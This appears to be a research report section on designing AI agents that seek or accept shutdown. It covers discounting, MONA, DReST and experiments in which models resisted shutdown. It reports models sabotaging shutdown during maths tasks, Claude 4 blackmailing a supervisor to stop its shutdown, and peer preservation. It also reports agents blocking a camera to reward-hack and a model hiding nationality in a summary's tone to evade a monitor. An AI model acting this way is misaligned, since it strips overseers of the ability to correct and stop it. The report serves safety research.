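A reader of Goldstein and Robinson's draft described how offering an AI shutdown as a reward might go wrong. Suppose an AI has to produce an assistant for safety research in exchange for access to its own shutdown button. It may find it easier to restrain a badly behaved assistant than to give the assistant good goals. People test the assistant, find it useful and let the first AI shut down. The restraint then disappears, and the assistant starts working towards its real goal.

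### Which copies count as "itself"

The pseudonymous writer Gwern raised a more basic objection in the comments on Goldstein and Robinson's draft. Most discussions of short-sighted agents imagine one program on one computer. Gwern gave the example of AutoGPT, a hobbyists' program that pursues a goal by calling a language model over and over, and asked what it would mean for a swarm of such calls to shut "itself" off. Each call ends automatically once the model has produced its next piece of text. The surrounding program may keep running while the model is idle, and the weights may be on a company's servers, out of the agent's reach. It is also unclear whether a compressed, retrained or merged version of the model is still the same AI.

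Goldstein and Robinson replied that an AI with general intelligence at or above human level will probably have some idea of what counts as itself, and that designers could define shutdown using that idea. For agents that keep a written record of their experiences, shutdown could mean that the record stops growing. Gwern answered that such an agent could keep a second record in working memory, or write a program that copies it to other computers. Gwern also rejected the reply about successors, arguing that if a new AI is not "itself", a goal of shutting itself down gives the first AI no reason to care whether the new one ever stops.

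Gwern's objection is convincing against a goal stated only as "shut yourself down", because how hard the goal is to reach depends largely on what "yourself" covers. If it covers only the running program, shutdown is easy and the agent has little reason to become more capable, though copies may keep running. The agent may need to prepare a great deal if "yourself" includes every copy. Suppose it has one attempt, all copies must stop, and each has an independent 99 per cent chance of stopping. With a discount rate of 1 per cent a day, the agent would wait up to one day to make success certain if there is one copy, and up to 100 days if there are 100. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge an extreme version in which an AI identifies with all its copies and similar systems, and tries to destroy the world to be sure that they are all off.

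They also mention an AI that thinks it ceases to exist whenever it changes. Such an AI could satisfy its goal by rewriting itself, which would leave a more capable system running.

Designers could avoid relying on the AI's idea of itself by listing the programs and files that must stop, and penalising the AI for making copies that are not on the list. Gwern objects to fixes of this kind because a definition broad enough to catch every dangerous copy or successor already requires solving the hard part of the problem. Selection makes gaps in the definition more serious, because if one copy in a hundred loses the wish to shut down and the others all stop, only the copies that want to keep running are left.

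### Helping similar AIs to shut down

An AI may have a reason to help other AIs even if it doesn't count them as itself. Conitzer imagines many shutdown-seeking AIs in similar situations. Just before shutting down, one of them could take a little time to help the others shut down too. Evidential and functional decision theory may recommend this, because an AI that helps has reason to expect that similar AIs will help it. Causal decision theory would not recommend it, because helping the others doesn't cause the AI's own shutdown.

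Giving this help could delay shutdown considerably. Suppose an AI has one attempt, with a 50 per cent chance of success alone and a 90 per cent chance if similar AIs help. If it discounted at 1 per cent a day and its choice always matched theirs, it would accept a delay of up to 59 days to help them. If deciding to help made it only 10 percentage points more likely to receive help, it would accept a delay of less than eight days.

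Conitzer suggests rewording the goal as "to shut yourself down without outside help from other AIs", which might remove this incentive. But an AI following that instruction would still have to decide whether help from one of its own copies counts as outside help.

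## What trained systems do

In machine learning, the discount factor γ is a setting in the training program, rather than a property of the agent as this report has treated it so far. The program uses γ to decide how much credit an action gets for later rewards, then adjusts the model's weights to make well-credited actions more likely, but γ itself does not become part of the model. A system trained with a γ of 0.99 might learn to discount later rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, or it might just learn habits that score well at that setting. Nobody could tell which until it faced a choice unlike those in training.

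The learning algorithm also affects how an agent behaves. Krueger and colleagues found agents that cooperated with their future selves even with a discount factor of zero. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2017 test by Leike and others in a gridworld, a small simulated board on which an agent moves from square to square. In that test, an agent trained with Rainbow, which learns the value of each action, allowed shutdown, while one trained with A2C, which adjusts the agent's behaviour more directly, resisted it. The value of r in the stopping rule therefore cannot be calculated from the reward and γ alone.

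### Language models trained to be brief

Developers have usually trained chat models without discounting. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) notes this about the standard methods that use human feedback. The training episodes typically ended with an answer, so the models had no practice in weighing this month against next month. Training without discounting therefore does not imply that chat models behave like the agent with γ = 1 in the earlier formulas, which is infinitely patient and would take any chance of endless reward.

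Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, used a discount factor, γ, below 1. They trained language models on maths problems and multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γ for every token (a word or piece of a word) of reasoning that came before it. On a set of school maths problems, Qwen2.5 7B's average response was 170 tokens long, compared with 218 after the same training without discounting. Its accuracy was 91.1 per cent in both cases. On a set of competition problems, discounting reduced Phi-4's average response from 1,134 tokens to 716, and its accuracy rose from 51 to 61 per cent.

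They also prove that when γ is close enough to 1, the best policy first maximises the chance of success and only then minimises the number of steps. Suppose a model can answer now with a 90 per cent chance of being right, or think for one more step and be certain. It answers now only if γ is below 0.9. This is the earlier stopping rule applied to tokens instead of days. With mild discounting, an agent avoids pointless delay but will still wait if that improves its chances enough.

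Stronger discounting shortened the responses further but could reduce accuracy. Ayoub and colleagues also warn that a model whose behaviour changes too fast under discounting can collapse, learning to stop early and losing its ability to reason. They prevented this by penalising large changes between updates. The collapse is a real version of the worry that an extremely impatient AI would never become intelligent.

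What the models learned depended closely on which parts of the response the discount counted. When it covered the whole response and not just the reasoning, models sometimes left out formatting that the grading program needed, or dropped zeros from long numbers. The experiments measured accuracy and length, so they don't show whether a model trained to be brief would also prefer a smaller reward today to a larger one next month.

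### Choices between money now and money later

Researchers can also estimate a model's discount rate by asking it to choose between money now and money later, as psychologists do with people. In an experiment in *Utility Engineering* (2025), models chose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. The researchers used these choices to work out how much later money each model treated as equal to $1,000 now. GPT-4o's answers closely fitted a hyperbolic curve but not a constant discount rate. The hyperbolic fit was better for larger models.

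One option was always immediate, so the experiment could not show whether GPT-4o would reverse a choice as the date approached, as a hyperbolic discounter would. The main analysis also excluded any model whose answers gave no consistent curve.

Inconsistent answers seem to be common. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports a similar test, in which models chose between a later payment of 25, 55 or 85 dollars and a smaller one today. A consistent chooser picks the later payment more often as the extra money grows, and less often as the delay gets longer. Most models, including several that reason before they answer, did not show this pattern.

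Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used a standard 27-question test for people and found that models were three to eight times more patient than people. The human figure for κ, the steepness of the hyperbolic discount curve, was about 0.013 per day. At that rate, a 30-day delay reduces a reward to 72 per cent of its immediate value, compared with 88 to 95 per cent at the models' rates. A shutdown-seeking agent with a single attempt, choosing between an 85 per cent chance of success today and certain success in a month, would wait if it discounted at the models' rates and try at once if it discounted at the human rate.

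These discount rates were not stable. Reasoning before answering made a model with 4 billion weights less patient and one with 8 billion more patient. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025), two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later rewards when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future. A discount rate measured in one setting is therefore a poor guide to a model's patience in another.

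Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models understand how a deadline affects a choice. They offered models $20,000 in six months or a larger sum, up to $500,000, in ten years, and gave a date by which the money was needed. When that date was one to five years away, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, the small model they studied most closely, still chose the larger sum about half the time. Its choice depended mostly on the order of the options, and the size of the reward made almost no difference.

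Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones scored 95 to 100 per cent on this test, including the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and o3. The smaller Claude models reached those scores with a simple rule of thumb that failed at longer horizons. An AI must at least pass this test to decide sensibly whether a research project would finish before its shutdown. If the weaker models showed restraint, it might only be because they failed to connect the deadline with the choice.

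All these experiments involve money that a model cannot spend. The answers may reflect what people write about saving, or the advice a user seems to want, and neither would determine how a model treats a reward of its own. Questions about the model itself provide slightly better evidence. In *Utility Engineering*, models of all sizes moderately favoured outcomes that would give an AI power without coercion, while larger models tended to be more opposed to coercive power. Larger models were also less willing to have their preferences reversed in future. Salib's argument depends on this reluctance, but a stated preference is weak evidence that a model would refuse an upgrade.

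Developers may eventually be able to set a model's patience directly. Rios-Sialer and colleagues located parts of Qwen3-4B that affect its choices between short-term and long-term options. By adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity, they raised the relative odds of a long-term answer by a factor of about 3.4, and the opposite pattern made short-term answers more likely. Adding a somewhat stronger pattern made the model's writing worse. The test with very steep discounting described earlier would need a tool like this. So far the tool has changed which answers a small model prefers, but it has not been shown to make a capable agent abandon a long project.

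### MONA: one-step training with a far-sighted overseer

Developers can train a model over a shorter horizon instead of measuring its horizon afterwards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) do this in *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward by doing something its designers don't want. The training program judges each action only by its immediate reward, which is equivalent to γ = 0. An overseer adds to that reward when an action looks likely to be useful later.

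MONA should discourage an agent from becoming more capable before shutdown, because the early steps of such a plan earn nothing and the benefits come later. Ordinary training reinforces the early steps because they lead to those benefits. Under MONA, they earn reward only if the overseer approves of them. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent then has an incentive to influence its present situation and reward, but not any later ones.

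One of their three experiments resembles taking control of the clock. In a gridworld called Camera Dropbox, an agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 points for each step. A camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can block the camera's view, carry on after the episode should have ended, and score with another box. The step penalty is much too small to deter this, since a second box would offset the loss from up to 100 extra steps.

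*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives results from data released with the original experiment. With ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5 per cent of cases, and did what the designers wanted in 7.7 per cent. With MONA and a perfectly informed overseer, the figures were 0 and 99.9 per cent. Ordinary training used γ = 1, so only the small step penalty gave the agent a reason to hurry.

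Farquhar and colleagues found that agents with longer horizons were more likely to block the camera, though the horizon could vary somewhat without causing harm. When they made the overseer's judgements less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but some horizons still let it succeed without blocking the camera.

The other MONA experiments used language models and only two steps. In one, a model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program, earning reward when the program passed. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but trivially easy. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

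In the other experiment, a model summarised a loan application and then decided on it using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the right answer, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. With MONA, it did not, and made the best decisions possible without that information.

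Reward hacking returned when the researchers based the overseer's approval on results. They let an unchanging copy of the model finish each loan decision and rewarded the summary according to how that decision turned out. The model again learned to hint at nationality. Similarly, an overseer who rewarded an AI's unapproved research for its good results would restore the AI's motive to do such research.

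Overseers in real projects won't be perfectly informed, so Heath replaced the ideal overseer with one learned from examples. The best agent trained this way never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent with so little training usually fails at everything, so its failure to block the camera is weak evidence that the method is safe.

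Even with a good overseer, MONA controls what training rewards, not the finished model's goals. Farquhar and colleagues say that a model might pursue a hack its training never directly encouraged if its developers had given it a character inclined to do so. MONA also can't prevent single-step hacks, and it may keep an agent from discovering good strategies that no overseer would have recognised. The researchers therefore don't recommend it for present systems, but offer it as preparation for much more capable ones.

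### DReST: a reward for not caring when shutdown comes

Thornley and colleagues try to remove the agent's interest in when it is shut down. They want an agent that does its task well however long it runs, but has no preference between a short run and a long one. They count an agent as having no preference if it chooses between the two at random.

Their reward function is called DReST, for "discounted reward for same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is everything the agent does from start to shutdown. The discount here is for repetition and has nothing to do with delay. The agent plays a long series of runs on the same board, collecting coins. In run i of the series, a coin of value c earns

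λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) · c/m.

N is the number of earlier runs in the series with the length the agent has now chosen, and k is the number of possible lengths. m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length, so a long run earns no more than a short one if the agent does its best in both. The constant λ is between 0 and 1, so the reward shrinks each time the agent repeats a length more often than its fair share.

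Suppose there are two lengths, λ is 0.9 and the agent has chosen the long run ten times in a row. If it does its best in the next run, it earns 0.59 for another long run and 1.69 for a short one. Over 32 runs, an agent that always chose the same length would earn a total of 15.9, while one that tossed a coin each time would earn about 32.7 on average. Strict alternation would earn slightly more than the coin, but the agent can't see or remember its earlier runs, so it can't alternate. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy chooses each length with equal probability and collects as much as possible in each.

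One test used a board where a run normally lasts four steps, but the agent can press a button that delays shutdown by another four. The best coin it can reach is worth 2 without the button and 3 with it. An ordinary discount factor of γ = 0.95 per step also applied, separately from λ. Agents trained with the usual reward nearly always pressed the button. The stopping rule predicts this if the larger coin takes four steps longer to collect, because its discounted value is then 3 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 2.4, which is still more than 2. The agents would prefer the smaller coin only if γ were below about 0.90.

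In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to neural networks. They trained the networks on 976 boards with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 others. They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written descriptions of similar choices. In the table, neutrality is 0 if the agent always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses two lengths equally often. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen.

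| System | Neutrality, usual reward | Neutrality, DReST | Usefulness, usual reward | Usefulness, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent on one board | 0.199 | 0.995 | 0.936 | 0.900 |
| Neural network (PPO), new boards | 0.000 | 0.747 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| Neural network (A2C), new boards | 0.000 | 0.769 | 0.635 | 0.742 |
| Language model, new prompts | 0.000 | 0.966 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On new boards, the networks trained with DReST collected a larger share of the coins than the others did. Their scores also fell less from the training boards to the new ones, so Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random helps keep an agent from memorising the training boards. The language model trained with the usual reward pressed the delay button in all 1,000 test cases. With DReST, it pressed the button in 436 and took the best available coin every time.

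The formula divides by m, the largest reward available for each length, which a designer may not know. Thornley and colleagues therefore left out the division and varied the value of one coin from 0.1 to 10 while keeping the other at 1. Neutrality remained above 0.5 throughout, which means the agent still chose its less frequent length at least 11 per cent of the time.

Choosing at random between two certain outcomes does not by itself show that an agent would accept shutdown. Thornley and colleagues connect the two by comparing the agent to someone who is happy to decide by tossing a coin, and so would give up nothing to bias it. An agent with no preference between a short run and a long one should likewise give up nothing to make the long run more likely. They call this argument plausible but "somewhat speculative".

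Cullen and colleagues ran a small test of this with 100 prompts in which a language model could influence a human overseer's decision about when to shut it down. In their example, the model collects 21 coins if shutdown comes early and 46 if it comes late. Influencing the overseer reduces these to 8 and 30 but raises the chance of a late shutdown from 10 to 75 per cent, so the average rises from 23.5 coins to 24.5. The model would be accepting a loss to gain more time, which is close to the choice this report examines.

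The model trained with the usual reward chose to influence the overseer 91 per cent of the time, and the DReST model 47 per cent. The reduction is large, but a neutral agent would never make this choice. A model that had learned to answer such questions at random would also score close to 50 per cent. The prompt described influencing the overseer as the way to "maximise expected value", which may have raised both percentages.

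An agent that passed this test perfectly could still have an incentive to become more capable. According to the theory, it acts as if it can't change the chances of an early or late shutdown, and adds up how well it would do in each case without weighting the cases by probability. Suppose it earns a reward of 1 per step, shutdown will come after either 10 steps or 100, and an eight-step project would double its later earnings. The project cuts its total from 10 to 4 if shutdown comes early but raises it from 100 to 184 if shutdown comes late, so the agent starts the project. It would do so even if early shutdown were 99 per cent likely, when an agent that weighted the cases by probability would not. Neutrality alone removes only the incentive to delay shutdown, though designers could also give short runs more weight.

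### What models do when shutdown is close

The best-known shutdown experiments test leading language models and offer no reward for stopping or continuing. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad describes a test in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a list of maths problems. Partway through, each model was told that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted 88 to 95 per cent of the time.

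Instructions to allow shutdown made a large difference:

| Instruction | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None about allowing shutdown | 88–95% | 88–95% | 88–95% |
| Comply with shutdown requests | 0% | 2% | 72% |
| Comply even if it interrupts the task | – | – | 67% |
| Shutdown has priority over every other instruction | – | – | 2% |

Schlatter and colleagues conclude, according to Thorstad, that resistance may arise in some leading systems and be difficult to eliminate. Thorstad draws a weaker conclusion. The models had a task and no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt it, so it isn't surprising that they resisted when given no further instructions. Most of the resistance that continued despite a clear instruction came from Grok 4. The experiment was also only one study of one task, in which resisting did no significant harm.

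Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, found that three leading models stopped resisting shutdown when the instructions also explained how to comply. The models still did not resist when they were told that their developers would wipe them and install a more capable system. Thorstad therefore cautions against treating the original result as strong evidence that models resist when the request and the reasons for it are clear.

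The dispute is partly about motive. A model that blocks shutdown to finish its maths problems need not value its own survival, any more than Russell's coffee machine does. This makes the behaviour easier to prevent, because an instruction that puts shutdown first works much like a large shutdown reward. The behaviour could still be harmful, since a future system with a longer task and weaker instructions would have the same reason to resist.

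The experiment provides little evidence about whether a model facing shutdown would first become more capable, because the models could already get around the shutdown and doing so took almost no time. A model might resist whenever resisting is this easy, but not spend a month preparing to do so.

Thorstad describes another experiment, in which Claude 4 read fictional emails that implied a supervisor was having an affair and would shut it down at 5 p.m. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. It used the time it had left to try to prevent the shutdown, but again with abilities it already had.

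Models may also act to prevent other models from being shut down. Fortune (2026) reports on a University of California study of this behaviour, which the researchers call peer preservation. It became more common when models knew that other models existed in the scenario. The researchers suggest that models may be imitating the way people protect others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. If shutdown-seeking AIs also behave this way, it would complicate Conitzer's idea that they might help one another shut down, because an AI could want its own shutdown and still oppose the shutdown of others.

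### A direct test of waiting to improve

None of these experiments combines a reward for shutting down that shrinks with delay and a chance for the agent to become more capable first. The DReST boards have a button that delays shutdown, but shutdown earns nothing. In Camera Dropbox, an agent can remove the thing that would stop it without first gaining a new ability. The language-model tests have neither a known reward for shutdown nor a known discount rate, so their results can't show whether a model is following the stopping rule.

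A gridworld could combine the missing parts. Suppose an agent has one attempt at an exit that opens half the time, and earns 100 for leaving through it. A tool elsewhere on the board raises the chance of the exit opening to 99 per cent. If fetching the tool takes ten extra steps, the agent should do so only if the discount factor γ is above about 0.934. For 20 extra steps, the threshold is about 0.966.

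An agent trained with γ = 0.95 should therefore fetch the tool when it is 10 steps away and leave without it when it is 20 steps away. Researchers could train the agent on boards with many different distances and then test it on new ones. An agent that had learned to discount would change its choice at about the predicted distance, while one that had only learned to collect tools would fetch the tool at any distance. Shrinking the exit reward with every step would show whether the agent treats a falling reward the same way as discounting.

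A similar test of a language model would be harder to interpret. If the prompt stated the reward and the discount rate, the model might calculate the right answer even if the reward did not motivate it. Researchers would have to train it on the reward and then offer it a real way to improve, such as time to practise or better tools. The agent can also learn the fixed effect of the tool on the board from experience, but an AI considering its own improvement for the first time would have to guess how much more capable it would become.
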